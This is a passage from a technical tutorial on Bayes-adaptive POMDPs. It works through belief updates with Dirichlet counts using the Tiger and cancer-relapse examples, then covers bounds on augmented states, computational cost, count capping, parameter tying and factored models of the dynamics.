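A sensor known to be 62.5% accurate would give 0.625² ÷ (0.625² + 0.375²) = 0.735. The unknown sensor gives less because the counts are also updated under the wrong state. If the tiger is on the right, the first "left" was an error, which raises the probability of another "left" from 0.375 to 0.444. If the tiger is on the left, the probability rises from 0.625 to 0.667, a smaller proportional increase. The second "left" is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the tiger is on the left as if it is on the right, while the first was 1.67 times as likely.

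The gap grows up to the sixth agreeing reading and then slowly shrinks, as both beliefs approach 1:

| "Left" readings in a row | Belief in "left", unknown sensor | Belief in "left", sensor known to be 62.5% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.928 |
| 7 | 0.902 | 0.973 |

The belief passes 0.90, the one-step threshold for opening a door, after five readings with the known sensor and seven with the unknown sensor.

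Under this prior, after l readings of "left" and r of "right" in one episode, the odds that the tiger is on the left are (l + 3)(l + 4) ÷ ((r + 3)(r + 4)). With a known sensor, the belief depended only on the lead l − r, but now it also depends on the number of readings. A lead of two gives a belief of 0.714 if the readings were 2 to 0, but only 0.574 if they were 11 to 9, so a planner that tracked only the lead could not tell these cases apart. Twenty readings that split almost evenly suggest that the sensor is little better than a coin, in which case a lead of two is almost no evidence about where the tiger is.

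Opening a door resets the tiger's position, but the counts carry over to the next episode. If the agent opens a door after the two readings above, the new belief has four entries, because each of the two sets of counts can go with either position of the new tiger. The probability of each position returns to 0.5, while the counts (7, 3, 3, 5) keep their probability of 0.714.

### One set of counts per state sequence

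The two rows of the Tiger table correspond to the two hidden-state sequences that the agent cannot tell apart. In general, there is one row for every sequence of hidden states that could have produced the observations. Suppose the agent knows the sequence s₀, s₁, …, sₜ. The likelihood of any model (T, O) is then the product of the transition and observation probabilities along the sequence. If an event occurred N times, its probability appears N times in the product, which adds N to its prior count, as with the Beta distribution. The posterior for each row of T and O is therefore still a Dirichlet distribution.

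Since the agent doesn't know the sequence, it has to add up the results for all of them. The posterior is

g(sₜ, T, O | history) = Σ w(s₀ … sₜ) × Dirichlet(φ₀ + N, ψ₀ + M)

where the sum runs over the sequences that end in sₜ, and N and M are the numbers of transitions and observations that each sequence implies. The weight w of a sequence is its probability given the observations. It is proportional to b₀(s₀) multiplied by the count ratios Tφ and Oψ at each step, with the counts updated along the way. For the story in which the tiger was on the left for both readings, this is 0.5 × 5/8 × 6/9, the same product as in the step-by-step calculation. Ross and colleagues show that the belief over augmented states is exactly this posterior, with the weights of the mixture as its probabilities.

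They also derive the posterior one step at a time. Each component that ended in the previous state s leads to one component in the new state s′, so the number of components for s′ is the sum of the numbers for all the previous states. (The 2011 paper prints a product at this point, but its formula adds them.)

Only one sequence of states occurred, so only one pair of count tables is correct. Ross and colleagues suggest treating the correct counts as another hidden state variable, which the agent tracks through its observations just as it tracks the tiger. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, note that the prior and the history fully determine the counts once the history includes the states.

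The uncertainty therefore has two layers, because the correct counts define a distribution over the true probabilities, and the belief is a distribution over what the correct counts are. In the Tiger example, after two "left" readings, the agent's density for the probability of hearing "left" when the tiger is on the left is 0.714 × Beta(7, 3) + 0.286 × Beta(5, 3), with a mean of 0.679. If a lamp had shown the agent that the tiger was on the left, the density would be Beta(7, 3) alone, with a mean of 0.7. Without the lamp, the agent learns less from the same two readings because it doesn't know for certain where the tiger is.

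### Unknown transitions and unknown observations together

In the Tiger example, only the sensor is unknown. Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes*, describe a case in which the transition probabilities are unknown too. A cancer patient in remission may relapse slowly or aggressively, with unknown probabilities, and a doctor follows the disease through a blood marker. On a logarithmic scale, the marker stays at 0 during remission and, without treatment, rises by 1 per visit in a slow relapse and by 2 in an aggressive one. The marker is still at 0 when a relapse starts. The doctor sees only a noisy measurement of the marker, with an error of −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2, and the probabilities of these errors are also unknown.

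Cleynen and colleagues formulate this as a Bayes-adaptive POMDP but consider solving it well beyond the scope of their review. Updating the belief over a couple of visits is easy, though. Suppose the prior counts for an untreated patient in remission are 5 for staying in remission, 2 for a slow relapse and 1 for an aggressive relapse, and the prior counts for measurement errors of −2 to +2 are (1, 2, 4, 2, 1). The patient starts in remission and gets no treatment, and the first two measurements are 0 and 2.

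The first measurement does not help to tell the three conditions apart, because the true level is 0 in all of them. It does add one to the count for an error of 0, which becomes 5 out of 11. At the second visit, the possible explanations are:

| Condition at the second visit | True level | Error | Probability | Transition counts | Error counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| remission | 0 | +2 | 0.238 | (7, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 5, 2, 2) |
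| slow relapse, just begun | 0 | +2 | 0.079 | (6, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 5, 2, 2) |
| aggressive relapse, just begun | 0 | +2 | 0.040 | (6, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 5, 2, 2) |
| slow relapse since the first visit | 1 | +1 | 0.286 | (5, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 5, 3, 1) |
| aggressive relapse since the first visit | 2 | 0 | 0.357 | (5, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 6, 2, 1) |

For example, the last row, an aggressive relapse at the first visit followed by a measurement without error, has the weight 1/8 × 5/11. Dividing this weight by the sum of all five gives 0.357.

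Each row is a different explanation of the measurement of 2 and changes different counts. If the patient is in remission, the test is noisier than the prior suggested and relapses are a little rarer. If the patient has had an aggressive relapse since the first visit, the test is more accurate and aggressive relapses are more common. The doctor therefore has to infer the patient's state together with the test's accuracy and the relapse rates. A later measurement of 4 would make the last row more likely, which would also change the estimate of how accurate the earlier measurements were.

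### How long the list can get

The Bayes-adaptive POMDP has infinitely many augmented states, since the counts can grow without limit. An exact belief is practical only if the agent has to track finitely many of them at a time. Ross and colleagues prove that if the original problem has |S| states, at most |S|^(t+1) augmented states have positive probability after t steps.

The proof is by induction. At the start, every augmented state with positive probability has the same prior tables, so there is at most one for each hidden state, or |S| in all. Now suppose that there are at most |S|^t after t − 1 steps. In the next step, the current augmented state, the action, the observation and the next state s′ together determine which two counts go up. The agent knows the action and the observation, so each augmented state leads to at most |S| new ones, one for each possible s′. After t steps there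 are therefore at most |S|^t × |S| = |S|^(t+1).

The bound equals the number of sequences s₀, …, sₜ, but the actual list is often shorter, for two reasons. The first is that many sequences are impossible. The medical example has 82 states, so the bound after two visits is 82³ = 551,368 augmented states. The actual number was five, because the starting state was known and a relapse, once begun, follows a fixed course. Likewise, the list in the Tiger problem grows only when the agent opens a door.

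Second, different sequences can lead to the same augmented state. Suppose the agent hears "left" once in each of ten episodes and opens a door after each. By the start of the eleventh episode, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences of tiger positions. But the counts depend only on how many of the ten earlier tigers were on the left. That leaves 11 possible sets of counts, each with two possible positions for the current tiger, so the list has 22 entries. The third step of the update algorithm merges duplicates by adding to the existing entry.

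Merging helps less when there are more counts, because two sequences must then match on more numbers. In most problems with unknown transitions, the exact list soon becomes too long to store, so practical systems keep a sample of it.

### Why one belief and not two

Keeping separate beliefs about the state and the dynamics, and updating each with the help of the other, would take much less computation, but it would lose the dependence between them. In the Tiger example, the tiger's position determines the counts after the first "left" reading. The counts are (6, 3, 3, 5) if the tiger is on the left and (5, 3, 4, 5) if it is on the right.

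Keeping separate beliefs about the tiger's position and the counts preserves the individual probabilities but loses the connection between them. The agent then believes "left" with probability 0.625 and, independently, (6, 3, 3, 5) with probability 0.625. To update on a second "left" reading, it has to average over both sets of counts for each tiger position. The reading then has probability 0.651 if the tiger is on the left and 0.401 if it is on the right, so the new belief in "left" is 0.730. The exact answer is 0.714, and a sensor known to be 62.5% accurate gives 0.735. Separating the beliefs therefore removes about three quarters of the correction for not knowing the sensor's accuracy.

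The belief about the counts is worse. The separate version assigns probability 0.42 to the counts (6, 3, 4, 5), which would mean that one of the two readings came from a tiger on the left and the other from a tiger on the right. That is impossible because the tiger did not move between the readings.

The connection also matters when the agent later finds out where the tiger was. Suppose a lamp comes on after the second reading and shows the tiger on the right. This removes the first row of the exact belief, leaving only the counts (5, 3, 5, 5). The agent has learned that both readings were wrong, and its estimate of the sensor's accuracy for a tiger on the right falls to 0.5. With separate beliefs, the lamp changes the belief about the tiger but not the belief about the sensor. The same applies to other delayed evidence about the state, such as a biopsy result a month after a doubtful blood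 test.

The readings also connect different parts of the dynamics. The prior treats the sensor's accuracy on the left and on the right as independent, and they remain independent within each row of the table but not across the mixture. After two "left" readings, the row with the higher probability of hearing "left" from a tiger on the left (0.7) has the lower probability of hearing it from a tiger on the right (0.375). The other row has 0.625 and 0.5. If the agent learned that one probability was higher than it had thought, it would lower its estimate of the other.

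### What the construction takes for granted

*The states are known.* The designer has to list all the states, actions and observations in advance. If the tiger could also be behind neither door, the tables would have no row for readings in that situation. The update would attribute those readings to one side or the other, distorting the counts for both. Ross and colleagues mention a method by Doshi-Velez that lets the number of states grow while the agent explores.

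*The rewards are known.* Ross and colleagues argue in their 2007 report that this assumption is usually reasonable, since the designer specifies the reward along with the task. If the rewards are unknown, the designer can add parameters for them to the augmented state and update those parameters the same way as the counts.

*The priors are independent Dirichlet distributions.* Each update therefore just adds one to a count, but data about one state don't change the estimates for others, as with the robot on the slippery floor. After 100 readings from a tiger known to be on the left, 85 of them correct, the estimated accuracy is 0.83 on the left and still 0.625 on the right. If the designer knows that the sensor works equally well on both sides, using one pair of counts for both would give better estimates and make the problem smaller.

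A single Dirichlet distribution also cannot represent the belief that a sensor is either 85% or 65% accurate. The construction can handle this if the initial belief contains several sets of prior counts, each with its own probability. For example, the designer could assign probability 1/2 each to counts of (850, 150) and (650, 350) for correct and wrong readings. In one RockSample experiment, Ross and colleagues start the robot with four equally likely descriptions of its sensor. With m sets of prior counts, the bound on the number of augmented states becomes m × |S|^(t+1), and the proof is otherwise unchanged.

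*The dynamics do not drift.* The counts weight all readings equally, which is correct only if they all came from the same probabilities. Suppose a lamp lets the agent check its readings, and the counts have reached (170, 30), for an estimated accuracy of 0.85. The sensor then wears out, and its accuracy falls to 0.65. After another 200 readings, of which 130 are correct, the counts are (300, 100). The estimate is now 0.75, with a 95% interval from about 0.71 to 0.79, which excludes the sensor's accuracy both before and after it wore out.

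A designer who expects this kind of change can include it in the state. A state could consist of the tiger's position and the sensor's condition, "new" or "worn", with separate counts for the accuracy in each condition and for the probability of wearing out. These probabilities are fixed, so the exact update applies again. But adding the sensor's condition doubles |S|, the number of states, which is the base of the bound |S|^(t+1).

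## Estimating the cost at a given problem size

The computation needed for exact planning is roughly the product of three numbers: the counts in each augmented state, the augmented states in each belief, and the beliefs the planner examines before it acts. Doubling the number of Tiger states to track whether the sensor is worn triples the counts in each augmented state from 24 to 72, and raises the bound on the number of augmented states after ten steps from 2,048 to about 4 million. A designer can make such estimates before writing any code.

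### Three numbers that multiply

The full transition and observation tables together have

|S|² × |A| + |S| × |A| × |Ω|

counts. The first term usually dominates, and |S| is often exponential in the number of things the state describes. A network of n computers, each either working or failing, has 2ⁿ states, so every extra computer makes the tables roughly four times as large.

The number of augmented states after t steps is at most |S|^(t+1), but that bound allows for every state leading to every other. If the prior rules out all but k next states for each state and action, the same induction gives a bound of |S| × k^t, or k^t when the agent knows where it starts. This bound can be much smaller and still be too large to be useful. On a nine-lane road where each of nine cars either comes one cell closer or stays put, k is 2⁹ = 512. After ten steps from a known start, there are at most about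 10²⁷ augmented states, compared with about 10⁸⁷ under the general bound.

The third number comes from planning ahead. The planner of Ross and colleagues builds a tree of beliefs. It tries every action from the current belief, updates the belief for every observation that could follow, and repeats this from each new belief down to a fixed depth D. It scores the beliefs at the bottom by their best immediate reward, then works back up, averaging over observations and taking the best action at each level. The bottom level has (|A| × |Ω|)^D beliefs. The agent discards the tree after each action and builds a new one.

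A small RockSample problem shows how the three numbers combine. The robot moves on a 3 × 3 board with two rocks, each good or bad, which makes 9 × 2² = 36 states. It has seven actions (four moves, taking a sample, and checking either rock from a distance), and a check returns "good" or "bad". If the robot knew none of the probabilities, each augmented state would have 9,576 counts. If the planner keeps only 16 augmented states per belief, one exact update can produce 16 × 36 = 576 new ones. If each of these gets its own copy of the tables, the update writes 5.5 million counts. A three-step lookahead makes 14 + 14² + 14³ = 2,954 updates, so the robot writes about 16 billion counts to choose one action.

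### Sizes of some test problems

The table gives the results of the formulas for test problems from the literature, assuming that the agent knows none of the probabilities and stores full tables. A particle is one sampled augmented state. The memory column is based on eight bytes per count.

| Problem | States, actions, observations | Counts per augmented state | Memory for 1,000 particles | Most augmented states after ten steps | Beliefs at lookahead depth 3 |
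|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2, 3, 2 | 24 | 192 kB | 2,048 | 216 |
| RockSample, 3 × 3 board, two rocks | 36, 7, 2 | 9,576 | 77 MB | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2,744 |
| Network, three computers | 8, 7, 3 | 616 | 4.9 MB | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 9,261 |
| Network, six computers | 64, 13, 3 | 55,744 | 446 MB | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 59,319 |
| Network, ten computers | 1,024, 21, 3 | 22 million | 177 GB | 1.3 × 10³³ | 250,047 |
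| Road, nine lanes | 9.1 × 10⁷, 3, 7 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹¹ GB | 3 × 10⁸⁷ | 9,261 |
| Grid, 32 × 32 cells | 4,096 states | 10⁷ (published) | 80 GB | 5 × 10³⁹ | – |

In the network problem, which Katt and colleagues used to test their tree search, the agent administers the computers. It can ping or reboot any one of them or do nothing, and it gets information only from a ping. The road and grid problems come from *BADDr* (Katt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). On the road, the agent changes lanes to overtake and sees only the distance to the car in its own lane. In the grid, it crosses from one corner to the other and sees a strip three cells wide in front of it. The count of 4,096 states for the grid assumes that the agent can face in four directions. The grid's last entry is blank because the paper gives a total for the parameters but not the numbers of actions and distinct observations.

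These estimates are for an agent that starts with no structural knowledge, but agents in published experiments often start with a lot of it. In the RockSample experiments of Ross and colleagues, the robot knew its transition probabilities and assumed that the sensor's error rate depended only on the distance to the rock. On a 3 × 3 board, that leaves about a dozen unknown counts. The rocks also don't change while the robot is only checking them. If it knows where it starts, its belief during that time therefore has at most 16 entries, with four sets of prior counts for each of four combinations of rock qualities. The bound of 10¹⁷ would matter if the robot also had to learn how its own moves work.

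The particles can also take less memory than the memory column lists. After t steps, a particle's tables differ from its prior in at most 2t entries, so particles with the same prior can share one copy of it and store only their own changes. In the six-computer network, each particle would store at most 200 changed entries after 100 steps, compared with 55,744 in a full copy. But the shared copy must still fit in memory, and for the road it would take about 200 million gigabytes.

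Large tables also take a long time to fill with data. The road has 2.7 × 10⁸ state-action pairs. An agent that made one move per second and never repeated a pair would need more than eight years to try them all. Its estimate for any untried pair would come entirely from the prior.

### Checking published sizes

Some published sizes disagree with the formula, and a designer who extrapolates from them can be wrong by a factor of four or more. Katt and colleagues give 55,744 counts for the six-computer network, which matches the formula exactly. But in their scaling experiment they give about 150 parameters for three computers and up to 5 million for ten, while the formula gives 616 and 22 million. They also describe the three-computer prior as 56 Dirichlet distributions with eight parameters each, which is already 448 parameters. The published 150 and 5 million are close to the formula's results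 for one computer fewer, 140 for two computers and 5.0 million for nine. A mistake in labelling the network sizes would explain this.

In their 2022 paper, Katt and colleagues report 10¹³ entries for the nine-lane road, but this is for a factored model, which stores counts for parts of the state separately. Even that model would take 80,000 GB per particle, and the method that used it ran out of memory. The full tables are about 2,500 times larger. The paper's formula for the number of states allows six values for the distance to a car, but its list of observations implies seven, from 0 to 6, which would make the tables larger still.

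According to the paper, a single particle for the 32 × 32 grid would need up to 10⁷ parameters, or roughly 40 GB. But ten million parameters at eight bytes each take 80 MB, so 40 GB would hold 500 particles. The grid experiment used only eight, which would take 640 MB. The 10⁷ figure also looks low, since 4,096 states give 16.8 million transition counts for every action. With three actions, a particle would take about 400 MB, a hundredth of 40 GB. Memory alone would therefore not rule out full tables for this grid on a large machine, though it does for the road.

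### Planning with known dynamics

The lookahead tree would take a lot of computation even if the agent knew every probability. The finite-horizon problem would still be PSPACE-complete, though Brice and colleagues point out that this result assumes the input gives the horizon in unary, with one symbol per step. The complexity seems to be unknown when the horizon is written as an ordinary number. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that the exact infinite-horizon problem is undecidable, with or without discounting, so no algorithm can solve every case.

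Discounting makes approximation possible because distant rewards hardly count. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, rewards after the first D steps can change the return by at most γ^D × R ÷ (1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and R = 100, this bound falls below 1 at D = 149. A full lookahead tree of that depth for Tiger would have about 10¹¹⁶ beliefs at the bottom.

Exact dynamic programming avoids the tree by working with plans. A plan for t steps consists of a first action and, for each observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. If there are N plans for t − 1 steps, there are |A| × N^|Ω| for t steps. In the Tiger problem, this gives 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three, 14 million for four and 6 × 10¹⁴ for five. Most of these plans are useless because others do better at every belief. Practical solvers discard the useless plans as they go, but in the worst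 case too many remain.

Finding an approximate answer is also hard in general, a subject covered in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011). *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) observes that the many existing algorithms lack either a better-than-exponential guarantee on running time or a guarantee on the quality of the answer. It gives an algorithm with both guarantees for decodable POMDPs, in which, on the usual definition, a short stretch of recent history reveals the state. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For another special class, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) shows how to approximate the best probability of reaching a target to any precision, but the algorithm takes triply exponential time, and whether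 a faster one exists is an open question.

The Bayes-adaptive POMDP inherits this hardness, because an ordinary POMDP is the limiting case where the prior counts are so large that experience no longer changes them. The approximate solvers also work on it. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out in *Belief-State Engine* that four common solvers need the transition and observation probabilities, or at least a simulator. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics has neither for the original problem, but it can get both for the augmented problem from the count ratios.

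### Capping the counts

Solvers that compute a complete policy in advance usually need a finite number of states, but the counts can grow forever, so Ross and colleagues cap them. When a row of the table has a large total, one more event hardly changes the probabilities, so the agent loses little by no longer increasing the total.

To make this precise, they compare two augmented states that have the same hidden state but different tables, and ask how far apart the expected returns of a single plan can be. The tables may disagree about the next event, and the cost of that disagreement is limited because the whole future is worth at most R ÷ (1 − γ). They go on disagreeing at later steps, but discounting shrinks the effect. Adding up all the steps gives

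difference ≤ 2γR ÷ (1 − γ)² × (D_T + D_O + C)

where D_T and D_O measure how far apart the expected transition and observation probabilities are in the worst rows. The term C covers tables that agree now but will react differently to new data, such as the counts (17, 3) and (170, 30).

Ross and colleagues then choose the cap so that replacing a table with a capped one changes the value of any plan by less than a tolerance ε. For transitions, the total of a row never has to exceed

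N = max( |S| × (1 + ε′) ÷ ε′, 1 ÷ ε″ − 1 )

with ε′ = ε(1 − γ)² ÷ (8γR) and ε″ = ε′ × e × ln(1/γ) ÷ 4, where e is about 2.718. For observations, |Ω| takes the place of |S|. If a new event takes a row past N, the agent multiplies each expected probability by N and rounds down. With an unrealistically small cap of 20, a sensor with counts (17, 3) that gives another correct reading would go to (18, 3) and then back to (17, 2). The rounding matters at this size, since the estimated accuracy jumps to 0.89 when it should be 0.86. Repeated rescaling also gradually erases old data, so a small cap acts like a short memory.

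The caps that come with a guarantee are very large. For γ = 0.95, R = 100 and ε = 1, the second term in the formula gives N = 8.7 million for each pair of state and action in problems with up to 28 states. With more states, the first term is larger, and it gives 10.9 million for RockSample, which has 36 states. An agent that repeated one action in one state every second would need 101 days to reach 8.7 million. With γ = 0.99, the cap rises to about 1.2 billion.

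The agent may also lose more than the tolerance ε, because ε applies to a single replacement and the finite problem makes one whenever a row passes its cap. The errors can add up to ε ÷ (1 − γ) in the value of a plan, and the return of the policy that looks best in the finite problem can fall short by up to twice that. With ε = 1, the loss is therefore guaranteed to be at most 40. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 takes ε = 0.025 and a cap of about 349 million.

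A loss of 40 is large for a problem like Tiger. With a sensor known to be 85% accurate and the same discount, the policy of listening until one side leads by two readings earns about 19.4. An agent that only ever listens earns −20, which is about 39.4 less, so a guarantee of losing at most 40 would not rule it out.

A finite number of states does not make the problem solvable either. With a cap of 8.7 million, a row with two outcomes can hold about 3.8 × 10¹³ different pairs of counts. If only the Tiger sensor is unknown, there are two such rows and two positions for the tiger, giving about 3 × 10²⁷ states. If all 24 counts are unknown, there are about 10¹⁶³. Ross and colleagues warn that the finite problem may be intractable even for small domains, and they plan online instead. An online planner considers only the tables it can reach within a few steps, so it needs no cap. The bound is a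 worst case, and a much smaller cap may work well in practice, but the designer has to test it.

### Where the cost falls

In problems with few states and long runs, the list of augmented states is the first thing to become too large. Tiger has tiny tables and a modest tree, but after 100 episodes there are 2¹⁰¹ possible sequences of tiger positions. If only the sensor is unknown, merging duplicates leaves at most 2 × 251² = 126,002 augmented states after 250 "left" readings and 250 "right" ones. That is manageable for tracking but not at every node of a lookahead tree, and unknown transitions would produce far more combinations. Keeping a limited sample of augmented states prevents this growth but adds some error to the belief.

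The tables grow fastest when the state combines several variables, as in the network and road examples. Sampling doesn't help much, because even one full table may not fit in memory. The designer has to reduce the number of unknown parameters, either by fixing the probabilities that are known or by letting several situations share the same counts. This also shortens the list of augmented states, because sequences that differ only in details the counts ignore lead to the same tables.

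Neither change shrinks the lookahead tree, whose size depends only on the number of actions, the number of observations and the depth. The ten-computer network has 63 branches per step however compactly the agent stores its dynamics, which gives about 10¹⁸ beliefs ten steps ahead. Problems with many actions or long-delayed rewards therefore need a planner that samples the tree and concentrates on promising branches. The nine-lane road, by contrast, has only 21 branches per step, fewer than the six-computer network's 39, but its tables are about 400 billion times larger.

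## Reducing the number of unknown parameters

Ross, Pineau and colleagues replaced the 504 observation counts in the full tables for 3 × 3 RockSample with at most six sensor accuracies. Five of the robot's seven actions give no information about the rocks, so the designer can fix their 360 counts in advance. The other 144 belong to the two checks, which each have two counts for each of the 36 states. Ross and colleagues assumed that a check's accuracy depends only on the distance to the rock, not on whether the rock is good or bad. There are only six possible distances between two cells on a 3 × 3 board (0, 1, √2, 2, √5 and √8), so at most six accuracies remain. Fixing the robot's known movements removed another 9,072 transition counts.

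### Fixing and sharing probabilities

Parameter tying lets several situations share one set of counts, which saves both memory and data. With separate counts, the robot would need 720 checks to collect ten readings for each of the 72 combinations of check and state. With tied counts, 60 checks give ten readings for each distance, and checking one rock also improves the estimates for the other. In the experiments, after about 50 episodes, the robot's return matched that of a robot that knew the true sensor. It also recovered from bad priors. With a far too optimistic prior of one wrong reading and 16 correct ones at every distance, it made mistakes that lowered its return early on, but came close to the best possible return after about 80 episodes.

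The same paper introduces the Follow problem, in which a robot has to stay near one of two people and can identify the person only by how they move. The person's position lies on a 5 × 5 grid around the robot, and full tables would have about 14,000 counts. Ross and colleagues fixed the models of the robot's movement and sensor, and assumed that each person chooses among five moves with the same probabilities everywhere. That leaves ten counts, five for each person. The robot learned how both people moved, even though the prior gave the second person a 30% chance of moving east and the true figure was 80%.

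Fixing a probability at the wrong value also distorts the estimates of the parameters left free, because the update can fit the data only by adjusting those. Suppose the Tiger sensor is 85% accurate and the designer assumes that the tiger stays put while the agent listens, but it actually changes sides with probability 0.1 before each reading. Successive readings then agree 70% of the time, and readings five steps apart agree only 58% of the time. If the tiger never moved, the first figure would imply a sensor accuracy of 81% and the second an accuracy of 70%. The agent therefore underestimates the sensor's accuracy, because its model cannot attribute any of the disagreement to the tiger's movement.

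Tying parameters that actually differ causes an error that no amount of data can correct. Suppose a RockSample sensor recognises 90% of good rocks but only 60% of bad ones. If the robot checks both kinds equally often, the single tied accuracy settles at about 0.75. After three "good" readings, the robot's belief that a rock is good rises from 0.5 to 0.96, when it should be 0.92. More checks only make the robot more certain of 0.75, because the tied counts cannot record the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of rock. A designer who doubts a tie can include both versions in the initial belief, one with shared counts and one with separate counts, and use the readings to choose between them.

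### Counts on a network of features

Tying parameters by hand works if the designer can identify which situations are alike. Factored models share counts more systematically. They describe the state by several features, such as whether each computer in a network is working, and list each feature's parents, which are the features that directly influence it at the next step. The diagram that connects parents to children is a Bayesian network. Each feature has a small table with one row for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a whole transition is the product of one entry from each table.

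For example, suppose ten computers form a ring, and whether a computer works at the next step depends only on the action and the current condition of that computer and its two neighbours. For each action, a computer's table then has eight rows of two counts. All the tables, including those for observations, have about 3,500 counts in total, compared with 22 million in the full tables. The agent also learns faster, because each step adds a count to every computer's table, and each row covers many states of the whole network.

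Poupart and Vlassis (2007), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains*, proved that the exact Bayesian update still works on such a network. They start with a product of Dirichlet distributions, one for each row of each table. If the previous and next states were known, the probability of a step would be a product of single table entries. Multiplying the belief by this probability would add one to a single count in each row used, so the result would still be a product of Dirichlets. Since the states are hidden, the update sums over the possible previous states, and the belief becomes a mixture of such products. They also treat rewards as features of the network, so the agent can learn an unknown reward function with the same update.

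Factoring makes each augmented state smaller, but the number of products in the mixture can still grow by a factor of |S| at every step. Poupart and Vlassis reported no experiments. They assumed that the designer knows which features influence which, and left learning the network to future work.

Leaving a necessary parent out of the network is worse than including an unnecessary one. An unnecessary parent wastes data, since each irrelevant yes-or-no feature doubles the number of rows and halves the readings available for each. But if the designer of a Tiger agent leaves out the influence of the tiger's position on what the agent hears, listening can never change the agent's belief about the tiger.

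Some regularities are not independences. On the nine-lane road, the agent observes one car at a time, and which one depends on its lane, so the observation has the lane and all nine cars as parents. With seven possible distances for each car, the observation's table has 363 million rows for each action. A person could state the rule in one sentence, but a Bayesian network with ordinary tables has no short way to express it.

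### Learning which features matter

Katt and colleagues do not assume a known network in their 2018 paper on factored POMDPs. They add the network G to the augmented state, which becomes (s, G, χ), where χ is the set of counts for G's tables. G stays the same over time, as the model number did for a finite list of models. The belief is a joint distribution over the state, the network and the counts. The prior can be uniform over the possible networks or favour those with few connections.

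The belief can weigh networks against each other because each one predicts the data with a different probability. Suppose an agent has listened 20 times in a Tiger problem, ten times with the tiger on each side, and heard it correctly eight times out of ten on both. Suppose also that all the counts start at 1. Multiplying the count ratios reading by reading gives:

| Parents of the observation | Probability of the 20 readings |
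|---|---|
| none | 1 in 3,879,876 |
| the tiger's position | 1 in 245,025 |
| the tiger's position and an irrelevant feature | 1 in 810,000 |

The third row assumes that the irrelevant feature splits the readings evenly. The correct network is 16 times as probable as the one without the tiger and 3.3 times as probable as the one with an unnecessary parent. Bayes' rule needs no separate penalty for complexity, because a network with more rows learns each row from fewer readings and predicts less well while learning.

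This calculation takes the tiger's positions as given, but the agent has to infer them. Katt and colleagues approximate the belief with particles, each with a network that never changes. As the agent discards unlikely particles and copies likely ones, all of them can end up with the same network, which may be wrong. Katt and colleagues therefore generate new particles, a step they call reinvigoration, whenever recent observations become too improbable under the current set. They sample a sequence of hidden states that could explain the entire history, propose a change to the network, and accept or reject it according to how probable the history is under the old and new networks. They then recount the transitions along the sampled sequence.

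They tested the method on three problems, against an agent with full tables, an agent that knew the correct network, and a version of their own agent without reinvigoration:

- *Factored Tiger* adds seven irrelevant yes-or-no features to the state, which makes 256 states. The agent's prior gives its hearing an accuracy of 60%, when the truth is 85%, and gives each of the eight features a 50% chance of influencing what it hears. The agent with full tables learned nothing useful in 400 episodes.
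- In *Collision Avoidance*, a plane crosses a grid and must not hit a moving obstacle that it sees imperfectly. A collision costs 1,000 and each change of height costs 1. The agent believes that the obstacle stays put 90% of the time, when it does so only half the time. After 500 episodes, no agent had finished learning, and the one with full tables was the slowest.
- In *Gridworld*, an agent with a noisy sense of its location walks to a visible goal. Moves succeed 95% of the time, except on certain cells, where they succeed 15% of the time. The agent does not know that these cells exist. The factored agents learned the problem in fewer than 200 episodes, and the agent with full tables had not done so after 500.

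In Factored Tiger, the structure-learning agents started out worse than the others because half of the initial particles had networks in which the tiger had no influence on the observation. Without reinvigoration, the average return then fell over time. Most runs went well, but occasionally the belief settled too early on a network that left out the tiger's influence, and the agent opened doors at random for an average return of −45.

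In Collision Avoidance, the full method did better than even the agent that knew the correct network. The likely reason, which Katt and colleagues also give, is that reinvigoration improves the counts as well as the network, and the agent with the known network did not use it. Some of the gain in these experiments therefore comes from tracking the belief better, not from the factored model. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2019), in *Bayesian RL in Factored POMDPs*, also note that some problems are too large even for Bayesian networks, and that reinvigoration needs more computation as the history grows, because it has to account for all of it.

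### What any description of the dynamics must satisfy

Full tables, tied counts and networks of features are different ways of recording what the agent knows about the dynamics. In *BADDr*, Katt and colleagues give a general condition under which such a record loses no information. They write θ for any such record and U for the rule that updates it after each step. For the ordinary Bayes-adaptive POMDP, θ consists of the two tables of counts, and U adds one to an entry in each.

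Let H be a complete history, including the hidden states, that ends in state s. The record is adequate at that point if it gives the same prediction as the history for every next state and observation:

Pr(s′, o | H, a) = Pr(s′, o | θ, s, a)

The left-hand side is the average over all models, weighted by their probability given H. The condition on the update, called the parameter update criterion, is that if this equation holds for all histories at one step, it still holds at the next step, after U has changed θ. If the initial record θ₀ also matches the average prediction of the prior, then by induction the equation holds at every step.

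They prove that the problem with hidden states (s, θ) is then equivalent to the original learning problem. After any sequence of actions and observations, the next observation has the same probability in both problems, and the expected reward is the same. An optimal policy for one is therefore optimal for the other with respect to the prior. Matching the one-step predictions is enough because, by the chain rule, the probability of a longer sequence is the product of its one-step predictions.

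The Tiger sensor illustrates the criterion. With prior counts of (5, 3), the chance of a correct reading is 0.625, and after one correct reading it should be 0.667. A record that stores only a fixed average of 0.625 fails because its first prediction is right but its second is wrong. Suppose instead that the sensor is either 85% or 65% accurate, with equal probability. To record what it knows about the sensor, the agent needs only w, the probability that the sensor is the 85% one. The first prediction is 0.75. A correct reading raises w from 0.5 to 0.567 by Bayes' rule, so the next prediction is 0.567 × 0.85 + 0.433 × 0.65 = 0.763, the correct average over the two sensors. This record passes and stores one number fewer than a Beta distribution.

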